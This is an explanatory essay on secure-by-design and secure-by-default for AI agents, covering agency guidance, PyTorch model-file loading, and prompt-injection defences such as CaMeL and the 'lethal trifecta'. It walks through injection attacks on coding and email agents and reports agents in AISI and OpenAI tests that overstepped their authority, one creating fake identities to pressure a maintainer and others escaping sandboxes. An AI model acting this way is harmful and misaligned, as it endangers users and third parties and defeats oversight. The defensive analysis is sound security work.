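# Secure by design and secure by default in deployed AI systems: protection and usefulness

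## What "by design" and "by default" mean for an AI system

"Secure by design" and "secure by default" are terms from software security. A product is secure by design if its protection comes from its structure and the way its maker developed it. It is secure by default if a customer can use it safely as delivered, with the protective settings already on at no extra charge. Both ideas are much older than current AI, and in 2023 they became official advice to AI makers. They have grown more pressing since, because many AI products now read mail, run programs and change files on someone's behalf, and an attacker who can steer such a product can use whatever access it has.

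### The parts of a deployed system

Most of these products are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The company that builds and ships the product, called the maker, adds the other parts. It writes standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's first word. The model also receives outside data, such as documents, web pages, emails and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. Tools are ordinary programs that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed form, which the surrounding software carries out. Permissions determine which accounts, files and network addresses those tools can reach. Settings determine which of these parts are switched on and who may change them. The organisation that puts the product to use is the deployer, and much of the argument about security is over whether the maker or the deployer should do the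 work.

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can read data and take actions over several steps. It runs in a loop. The model writes a tool request, the software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next request, until the task is finished or something stops it. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, contrasts agents with earlier generative AI, whose output a person typically checks before it is used. Agents can act without that check, which accounts for most of both their appeal and their risk.

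The characteristic attack on them is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads while working. Suppose a company sets an agent to watch a shared inbox, sort the messages and fetch any documents that senders link to. An attacker posing as a supplier sends a message that includes a sentence telling whatever assistant handles the mail to download a "viewer" from a certain address and open it. The software puts the whole message into the model's input. The model then outputs a request to download the file, the software carries it out, and the attacker's program is now running on the company's machine without any employee having clicked on anything. The outline of this case comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom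 co-signed.

The attack works because a language model receives the maker's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text. Nothing inside the model reliably separates text it should obey from text it should only read. Makers train their models to ignore instructions that turn up in the wrong place, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

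The company could also stop the attack outside the model, by giving the agent no download tool or by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. These are structural protections, meaning that ordinary code or isolation outside the model enforces the limit whatever the model outputs. Alternatively, the maker could ship the product with downloading switched off and let the customer turn it on, which is a protective default. Both approaches can make the agent less useful. An agent that cannot download anything cannot fetch documents, which was half of what the company wanted it to do.

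### How the agencies define the terms

The official definitions come from CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency first issued in April 2023 and expanded that October, together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries. The agencies call a product secure by design if its makers built it to give reasonable protection against attackers reaching devices, data and connected infrastructure. The standard is only reasonable protection, since the agencies accept that such products will still have vulnerabilities. They ask manufacturers to identify likely threats early and build protections into the blueprint, if necessary giving up attractive features that would give attackers more to target.

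The agencies define secure by default as "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". They compare it to the seatbelt, which comes with every new car. Customers may still change the settings, but they should know that they are taking on risk. The agencies want makers to publish a loosening guide that explains which protective defaults a customer can relax and the resulting risks.

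The agencies write that "Secure by default is a form of secure by design," although elsewhere in the guide they refer to "these two philosophies", as if they were separate. Default security is part of design because somebody has to choose the starting value of every setting, and that choice is a design decision.

The two still differ in who can undo the protection. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that customers can change a default but not the design. It also expects secure defaults to spread more easily, because making a setting safer conflicts less with a maker's wish to ship quickly than rebuilding a product does.

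In an agent, a single protection can involve both design and defaults. A sandbox is a structural protection, so it is part of the design. Whether it is running when the customer first starts the agent is a default, and whether the customer can switch it off is another design choice. A buyer therefore learns rather little from hearing that a product "has a sandbox".

The agencies apply all of this to makers of AI systems and models, though they say some practices may need modification. Lai and Spring of CISA argue more bluntly in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software, and that an attacker who can get in through its ordinary parts doesn't need clever attacks on the model. They concede that hostile inputs to a model, such as those that confuse a car or hide an object from a security camera's software, differ in practice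 from the input-checking problems that security engineers already know. The difference is greater for an agent, because a hostile input can trigger an action with the agent's own permissions.

### Three principles from 1975

Much of the thinking behind both terms goes back to a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder at MIT on protecting information in computers that many people share. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so designers had to rely on principles that make flaws fewer and less serious. They offered eight such principles, more as warnings than as rules.

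Secure by default descends from "fail-safe defaults", the principle that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who traced the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer leaves an entry off a list of permissions, a legitimate user cannot get in and complains, and the designer fixes the list. But an entry missing from a list of prohibitions lets in someone who should be kept out, and in normal use nobody notices.

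Under "least privilege", every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The inbox agent, for example, might be allowed to read one mailbox and fetch files from a few known suppliers, but not to install anything. Applying the principle requires knowing what the job is. An agent that takes open-ended requests has no fixed job, so its deployer must either guess in advance which privileges it will need or work them out for each task.

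Another principle on the list is "psychological acceptability", which means that the interface should be easy enough for people to apply the protection routinely, automatically and correctly. It should also match their existing picture of what they want to protect, because they will make errors if they have to translate that picture into a very different language. The rest of the list is technical, but this principle implies that a system's usefulness is part of its security. If protection depends on people applying it routinely, they will misuse protection they find awkward or avoid it altogether.

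The principles can also conflict. Fail-safe defaults are attractive because people notice when a system wrongly refuses a request. But they are usually in the middle of a task, and the quickest fix may be to turn the protection off.

### A worked example: opening a model file

Loading model files in PyTorch, free software that many developers use to build and run AI models, clearly shows the difference between the two terms. A trained model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Developers save it to a file and upload it to a site such as Hugging Face, where other people download the file and then load it. Lai and Spring asked that systems that process model files guard against untrusted code.

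**The unsafe design.** PyTorch has long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can import and call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. An attacker can therefore put a command in a model file that runs while the victim is loading the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command that deletes the victim's files. Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a remote connection for the attacker. These attacks don't depend on a misconfiguration, because pickle is designed to run the instructions in the file.

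**The safer default.** In late 2022 PyTorch's developers added a restricted loader that reads the same pickle files but does not carry out a file's instructions to import code. It calls only the functions on a short approved list, enough to rebuild plain arrays of numbers. The approved list is a list of permissions in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Scanners for malicious models use lists of prohibitions instead, and Kellas and colleagues built two harmful models that got past two leading scanners.

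For more than two years, developers had to ask for the restricted loader. PyTorch (2025) made it the default in version 2.6, on 29 January 2025, and described the change as an important security improvement that breaks compatibility with older code. According to developer mikaylagawarecki's announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, files that contain only weights load as before, but files that store the whole model as a Python object now fail. Files with certain other contents, such as numpy arrays, fail until the user adds the functions they need to the approved list.

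Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. Of these, 219 (15.4 percent) held at least one model that the restricted loader would not open. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a single month.

Users can easily turn the restriction off. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* reproduces the error message they see, in which the first suggested fix is to reload the file without the restriction, but only if it comes from a trusted source. An environment variable can also turn the restriction off for every call that does not specify the setting. Some developers of other software have turned it off for their users. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a popular text-processing library, disabled the restricted loader in its own code because its models needed functions outside the list. Someone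 loading a flair model could therefore have the latest PyTorch, with its safer default, and still get none of that default's protection.

The loader itself also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a malicious file could run commands even with the restriction on, in version 2.5.1 and earlier. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It exposed users who had tried to be careful. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, observed in the advisory text in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* that users chose the restricted setting because PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and also made the restricted loader the default. A year later, Zhou had found another flaw. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reports that a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code in every version before 2.10.0, including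 several where the restricted loader was already the default.

The new default still made attacks harder. An attacker needed a line or two of Python to exploit the old loader, but now needs an unpatched flaw in the new one or a user who has turned it off.

In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format with no place for code. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each array's name and type, and then the raw numbers. Loading the file never runs anything from it, so there is no restriction to switch off. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the library in 2023, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the organisations behind the review took the result as grounds to move towards making this safer design their default format.

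Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the utility that converted old PyTorch files to the safe format could itself run an attacker's code. Casey and colleagues mention a similar problem from February 2024, when researchers at the firm HiddenLayer described how to hijack Hugging Face's online converter. The converter had to read the old file with pickle before it could write the new one, so the safe format did not protect the machine doing the conversion.

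Safetensors is also less convenient for users, because the file cannot hold the model's architecture and whoever loads it must get the model's code separately. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of weights-only files import this code, download it, or copy and paste it. That code can also be malicious, so some of the risk has moved from the model file to the code. Casey and colleagues also collected complaints about converted files that crashed on loading, converted models that performed worse, and one that behaved like the original model instead of the refined version its owner had saved.

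They also looked at more than 43,000 conversion requests that Hugging Face's tool had sent to model owners. Owners had accepted 13.9 percent and left 83.5 percent open. Anyone can trigger a request for any public model, so a fair part of the inaction is probably indifference rather than distrust. More telling, 98.7 percent of the older repositories that adopted the format kept their old PyTorch files alongside it. Kellas and colleagues found that about 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least a thousand monthly downloads still contained pickle files in March 2025.

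Safetensors was nonetheless among the most widely adopted formats of its kind by April 2026, when it joined the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). Security may not be the main reason. Casey and colleagues quote a developer who told a sceptic that the point was less the precaution than the much faster loading. This is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that protection should be easy to use, so that people apply it routinely.

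A file can be unsafe even if it contains data instead of code. Keras, another AI library, can save a whole model in a data format and has a "safe mode" that is on by default. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and other tools that are advertised as secure but still restore complete models. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious file run code. Their survey suggests that such labels make practitioners trust the settings more than they should. Safetensors avoids this problem mainly because it has so few capabilities.

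Better design can, however, reduce how much convenience is lost for safety. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its genuine models need, and permits only those. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 percent of 252 harmless ones, more than PyTorch's restricted loader could, although about a fifth of the harmless models still failed to load.

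Makers and deployers of agents must also decide, with more at stake, how much protection to put where no user can switch it off and how much to leave to settings that people can change. There are four main views. The first is to rely on the system's structure, using ordinary code around the model to keep an attacker from doing serious harm even after a prompt injection succeeds. The second is to ship the system with risky capabilities off until a customer deliberately turns them on. The third is to put capability first, on the grounds that people abandon or work around a system too restricted to finish its tasks, so its protections then do little good. The fourth is to match control to risk, with light controls on actions that are easy to undo and strict controls on those that are not.

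## The case for building protection into the structure

People who would build protection into an agent's structure assume that an attacker will sometimes take control of the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, argues for this approach by comparing the model to a program on an ordinary computer. The operating system limits which files a program can open, whether or not the program is well behaved. The paper argues that the software around a model should likewise treat it as an untrusted component and check each of its requests before carrying it out.

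A reference monitor is ordinary code that compares a requested action with a written policy and permits or rejects it. If an injection causes the model to request something harmful and the monitor blocks it, the group doesn't count that as a security failure. Training models to resist injections still helps because fewer harmful requests reach the monitor, but security must not depend on training alone. The same rule blocks a harmful request whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or a model pursuing the wrong goal.

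The group lists five principles for such a system. Two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, appeared on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list. Complete mediation means that every request passes through the monitor. Tamper resistance means that the agent cannot alter the monitor, its policy or anything else the checking depends on. Secure information flow limits where data can go after the agent has legitimately read it. The remaining principle, which the group calls "human weak link", is that the design has to account for people approving things they shouldn't, misconfiguring policies and writing bugs.

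### Three attacks and the missing rules

The group applies these principles to eleven published attacks on real products. In one, an attacker hid a prompt in a code file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read and followed. The agent then read a file of secrets and passed them to ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping has to look up a computer's name before contacting it. The name included the stolen data, so the lookup itself sent the data to the attacker's server. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted ping. Least privilege would have limited which shell commands the agent could run freely, and with which arguments. An information-flow rule that kept the contents of the secrets file on the machine would also have covered commands that nobody had thought to list.

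Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file. An injected prompt made it add malicious commands to its list of commands that run without approval, and the attacker's code then ran on the developer's machine. Tamper resistance would have stopped this by keeping the file where the agent could not write to it.

The third case, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is harder to fix. When the user asked for a summary, a prompt hidden in a message caused Copilot to search for private data and encode it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. The group finds failures of least privilege, complete mediation and information flow, and recommends filtering Copilot's output and requiring approval for access to sensitive data. It concedes that these defences would be incomplete, partly because nobody can list every safe web address.

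All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, but they are not a representative sample, since ten come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger. Naming a missing rule after an attack is also easier than writing it beforehand, and the group admits that in several cases the right permissions would depend on the task.

### Why the separation has to happen outside the model

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites used to build database commands in a language called SQL by pasting in visitors' text. A visitor who typed SQL could then read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries fixed this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database cannot execute that text.

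David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security professionals against expecting the cure for SQL injection to work for language models. A database distinguishes commands to carry out from data to store or search, but a language model does not. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the model bases its prediction on both the request and the hidden text. Training the model to resist, or marking where the CV begins and ends, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

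David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. Designers should ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and then constrain those tools with safeguards that don't involve a language model. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule he borrows from an exchange between developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

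None of this proves that a model could never learn the distinction. David C says there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and the systems group calls its own version of the claim a conjecture. The case for structure requires only that models fail sometimes, because an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that for a detector, catching 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in application security.

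### From a fixed plan to CaMeL

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees. In the most restrictive, a customer service bot chooses from a short list of actions, such as fetching a link to the last order, and never receives the results. In another, a sales bot turns a customer's message into a database query and discards the message before writing its answer, so a demand for a discount planted in the message has no effect on the quote.

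A less restrictive design fixes the plan before the agent reads any data. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to two tool calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, which came from the user, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

This works only if the user supplies the recipient, but the agent often has to find it in a document that someone else wrote. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models to address this. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. It stores what it finds in named variables, which the privileged model can pass along without reading their contents.

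Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a hole in this arrangement and designed CaMeL to close it, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and mentions that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. From that request alone, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

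```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = quarantined_model("document Bob wants", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("Bob's email", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. It labels `address` as derived from the notes, which other people may have edited. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the user's policy. Reading the notes is always allowed, but sending an email requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is already trusted under the policy, the email goes out. Otherwise, the user must approve it first.

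An attacker might add a line to the notes telling any assistant to forward the user's whole inbox. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but the attack fails because that model has no tools and the program has no line that forwards an inbox. An attacker who understands the design would instead write that Bob's address has changed to one the attacker controls. The quarantined model would return the false address, and with two models alone, the document would go to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address carries its label, and because it isn't on the trusted list, the interpreter stops the email until the user decides.

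Labels also combine by fixed rules, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out for FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. Anything computed from a trusted and an untrusted value counts as untrusted. Each document also has a set of permitted readers, and a text based on two documents may go only to people in both sets. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one report and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of the two. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model read a variable's contents, but everything the model does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data.

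CaMeL catches things that a sandbox cannot, because its checks depend on where the data in an email came from. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that lets an agent send email also lets an injected prompt send secrets in a plausible email. The paper also recommends replacing CaMeL's Python with a smaller language built for the purpose, because several Python features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

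### Keeping three capabilities apart

Most people who assemble agents will not write an interpreter. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises them never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Users can easily create the combination by accident, because they connect tools from many suppliers and a single tool can supply all three. For example, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub let agents read public posts from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

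Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Because the third property includes making changes, the rule also covers attacks that damage something without stealing anything. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties at once, like the inbox agent described earlier, must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check.

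Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a task, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what can be guaranteed when an agent's tools are withdrawn and not restored. The paper compares an agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn from it only what the twin would also reveal. Suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that extracts a password reset code is a leak, but one that extracts the calendar is not, because the attacker could have obtained it by asking for a meeting.

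The main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. With this monitor, every plan is relatively secure whichever injections the model obeys, provided that each injection triggers a single call and that secrets don't influence when the model obeys. The monitor must act immediately, because an agent that reads the attacker's email and then a secret can send an injected message before it loses its sending tool.

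An agent that must answer an email after reading it cannot work this way. Dongol's criterion doesn't measure that loss, because the twin loses the tool too. A monitor that refuses every call passes perfectly, so checking whether the agent can still do its job requires a separate test.

### Agents that overstep with no attacker present

Limits outside the model also apply when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. There were 19 actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious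 code into a public software project, which included creating fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

No one had planted an instruction. The agents were working on their assigned challenge, and in some runs a prompt wrongly implied that it couldn't be solved within the rules. In other runs, agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

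No agent broke out of its sandbox, either. AISI had deliberately opened internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this a failure of authority rather than containment, because the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise. AISI cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it cannot tell how far the agents treated the situation as real. But it also observes that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented the worst outcomes.

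AISI is now building finer network controls and will require a justification for internet access, which amounts to least privilege. A list of permitted sites may not be enough, because developers download tools from GitHub, where the agent also submitted its malicious code. The controls would have to distinguish downloading from posting.

Another incident is more awkward for this view because the agents did get past the barriers. During OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to incomplete barriers, whereas some people conclude that a capable enough agent will find a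 way out of anything. OpenAI had restricted direct connections, but the package service could make outside requests on an agent's behalf, so mediation was incomplete, and its shared storage let information pass between runs that should have been isolated. That diagnosis is fair, but it also means that one poorly examined service inside the boundary can undermine the protection. The paper accepts that building and checking such systems is difficult.

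### Who writes the policy

Each of these designs takes some freedom away from the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security along seven dimensions, including which data an agent reads, which tools it has and who decides its sequence of steps. Someone has to write a policy that sets where an agent may operate on each dimension.

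A phone app's developer can declare the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent has no fixed job, so its developer can't do the same. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain the security policies themselves. This worries Willison, who has spent two decades around application security and still has trouble thinking such policies through.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) supports structural defences but shows how a reasonable-looking rule can block legitimate actions and still allow harmful ones. One of CaMeL's test policies allows a payment only if the recipient's details come from the user. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy would block the payment because the details are in the bill. Suppose another user asks the agent to repay Joe for a bouquet from a certain shop.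 The agent looks up the price online and a malicious page inflates it, but the payment goes through because the policy covers the recipient and not the amount.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes that the user write a single list of trusted websites and email contacts for every task. This takes little work, but the list would still include a trusted contact whose account someone had stolen.

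Kolluri and colleagues reduce how often the agent has to ask the user for approval. Their agent plans its actions to comply with the policies. When it cannot, it may ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user vouches for the email once and the agent completes all ten. In their tests, this reduced the number of requests without reducing the number of tasks completed. But vouching for an email is a bigger decision than approving one action, because any instructions hidden in the email become trusted too.

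The systems group wants software to translate a user's plain-language wishes into a formal policy and then verify the translation. They present this as an open research problem. Words such as "sensitive" have no fixed meaning that a program could check, and current systems mostly use a language model's translation without verifying it.

### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

A plan written before the agent has seen anything can fail for ordinary reasons. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address. A useful agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan may repeat the failed call indefinitely. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each test result determines the next step. The agent may discover halfway through that it needs a log file no one could have named at the start.

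Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and ask instead which narrower agents can do useful work safely.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead try to extend the fixed plan to an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent would seem to need a fresh decision at every step. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear, such as closing a cookie banner if there is one or logging in if the login page is showing. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and identifies which condition holds. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans in an earlier test with simpler tools. Roughly half of each plan went unused in any given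 run. The agent still finished far fewer tasks than the best unprotected agents.

Xiang and colleagues would let the plan change during the task and use a language model to judge whether each change is justified. The judging model would see only a structured summary of the proposed change, never the web page or email that prompted it, so an attacker would have much less opportunity to manipulate it. They prefer a fixed rule where one can do the job. They acknowledge that this approach gives up the formal guarantee. They aim to defeat low-effort attacks and make others harder, which is a more modest goal than CaMeL's and possibly a more realistic one for an agent that has to debug software.

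### What an attacker can still corrupt

An attacker can still influence content even when the plan is perfect and the policy is sound. The malicious calendar entry could rewrite the email to the boss. With Foerster and colleagues' agent, an attacker can put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The quarantined model detects a banner, and the agent follows its plan's instruction to close it, which clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, or asking another model to check, makes the attack harder, but they found ways around both checks.

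Secrets can sometimes leak by the same route. In Dongol's analysis of the two-model design, an injection can only corrupt an answer, but that answer may depend on everything the quarantined model received. If the model received a secret and the plan later sends the answer to an outsider, it sends the secret too.

Supporters reply that the design can keep such damage small. For an agent that collects invoices and emails them to the accounts department, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would have a separate model read each file and return only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can then do no more than get it classed as an invoice, which they could also have done with a real invoice.

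That reply is weaker when the model's answer is itself the decision. The job applicant in David C's example uses hidden text only to get a high score, which the recruiter's system can give without calling any tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend reading each CV in isolation during screening. This keeps one applicant's text from affecting another's score, but it doesn't stop applicants from raising their own.

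## The case for shipping systems locked

Structural protections still need settings, such as which sites the sandbox allows and which tools the policy permits. These settings already have default values when the customer starts the agent. Supporters of shipping systems locked want the maker to choose restrictive defaults. They argue that most customers lack the time or knowledge to secure a product themselves, and that customers who start with restrictive defaults have to loosen any protection deliberately.

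### Why configuration falls to the maker

CISA and its partners argue at length for shipping systems locked in their 2023 guide. Makers often choose open defaults so that customers can use every feature immediately, but those features also expose customers who never use them. Makers usually try to fix this with a hardening guide, which lists the settings customers should tighten.

The agencies criticise hardening guides. Some guides are hard to find, and others require the customer to write software or are written for readers who already know how attackers work. Some of the engineers who write them lack that knowledge too, so a customer can follow every step and gain little protection. Many organisations never learn that the guide exists, and an attacker can use it as a list of the product's weak points.

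Shipping systems locked also saves customers from repeating the same work. If ten thousand customers each spend a day hardening the same product, together they spend about forty working years on changes the maker could have made once. The agencies add that most small and medium-sized organisations cannot do this work, because they are short of expertise, money and time.

After a break-in, makers sometimes say the customer had not enabled a particular security feature. The agencies want the maker to say whether that feature would have prevented the attack and, if so, to consider turning it on for everyone at no charge. Makers would then treat the break-in as evidence about the default setting, not only as the customer's mistake.

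### Loosening guides, and settings that should not exist

When a product ships with a loosening guide instead of a hardening guide, customers who ignore the guide stay protected rather than exposed. The agencies want security practitioners to write loosening guides in plain language and to describe the business risk of each change. They also suggest tracking progress by the length of the hardening guide, which should get shorter with each version as its steps become the product's defaults.

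Several of the agencies' other tactics are for customers who have already loosened their security settings. The product should repeatedly remind administrators that it is in an unsafe state, much as a car chimes when the driver isn't wearing a seatbelt. It might also disable some key features until an administrator adds a second proof of identity to the account. The agencies recognise that too many alerts will teach people to ignore them, and leave manufacturers to solve that problem. They also propose templates that change many settings at once to match how much risk an organisation will accept, with low, medium and high security as a deliberately simple example.

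Tightening a default breaks things for some existing customers, as PyTorch's users found when its restricted loader became the default. The agencies still rank security above backward compatibility, and they want security teams to have the power to remove insecure features even if older systems stop working. They also want makers to give reluctant customers good reasons to upgrade rather than leave them vulnerable indefinitely.

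The most demanding tactic is to reduce the number of settings. Each new setting gives users something more to understand, so ideally a setting "should not exist", and the maker should build the most secure value into the product's design.

This is in tension with the agencies' recommendation, in the same guide, that the customer's senior executives balance security against other business needs. Executives cannot weigh a trade-off that the maker has already settled. The agencies also say that a senior business executive should approve any decision to accept a product's risks, with a formal record and regular reports to the board.

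Makers can follow both recommendations if they remove only the settings that no customer has a good reason to leave open. A clear example is a factory password shared by every unit, which the agencies want eliminated. Internet access is different because some customers need it and others don't. The guide gives no rule for deciding the harder cases between these two.

*The US Government is Working Globally to Shift Cyber Duties*, an analysis of the guide's April 2023 edition on the law firm Wiley's website, objects to this part of the programme. In its reading, the agencies expect providers to manage their customers' security choices and sometimes override them. It finds no clear distinction between a person who buys software in a shop and a large company that negotiates a contract, and little sign of public input. The October edition answered part of this objection. It drew on comments from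 hundreds of individuals, companies and trade associations, and it discusses customers of different sizes and levels of maturity. The objection still has some force, because a fixed setting treats a dentist's office the same as a bank whose security department may understand its network far better than any maker does.

Leaving trade-offs to executives is also hard in practice for agents. An executive can set a company-wide policy on whether agents may email outsiders, but won't decide whether a particular developer's agent may access a particular website. Much of the loosening of restrictions happens through small decisions like that.

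### What the agencies ask of agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026, applies the same thinking to agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest first checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

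In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an organisation puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and, to reduce friction, gives it wide access to the financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which allow the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log records only the actions of a trusted agent. A locked product would have given the agent almost no permissions at first and required someone to justify each addition.

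Under the heading "secure by default", the agencies recommend that an agent stop and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to a whole task.

The rule that an agent should stop when uncertain is hard to apply because something has to detect the uncertainty. The same guidance explains that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question lies beyond their knowledge. A model that has accepted a planted instruction may show no sign of uncertainty. Elsewhere the agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. "Uncertain" would then have to mean conditions that ordinary code can check, such as an unfamiliar recipient, a missing permission or two records that disagree. With such checks, the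 agent will often stop over harmless oddities and still carry out some attacks that trigger none of them.

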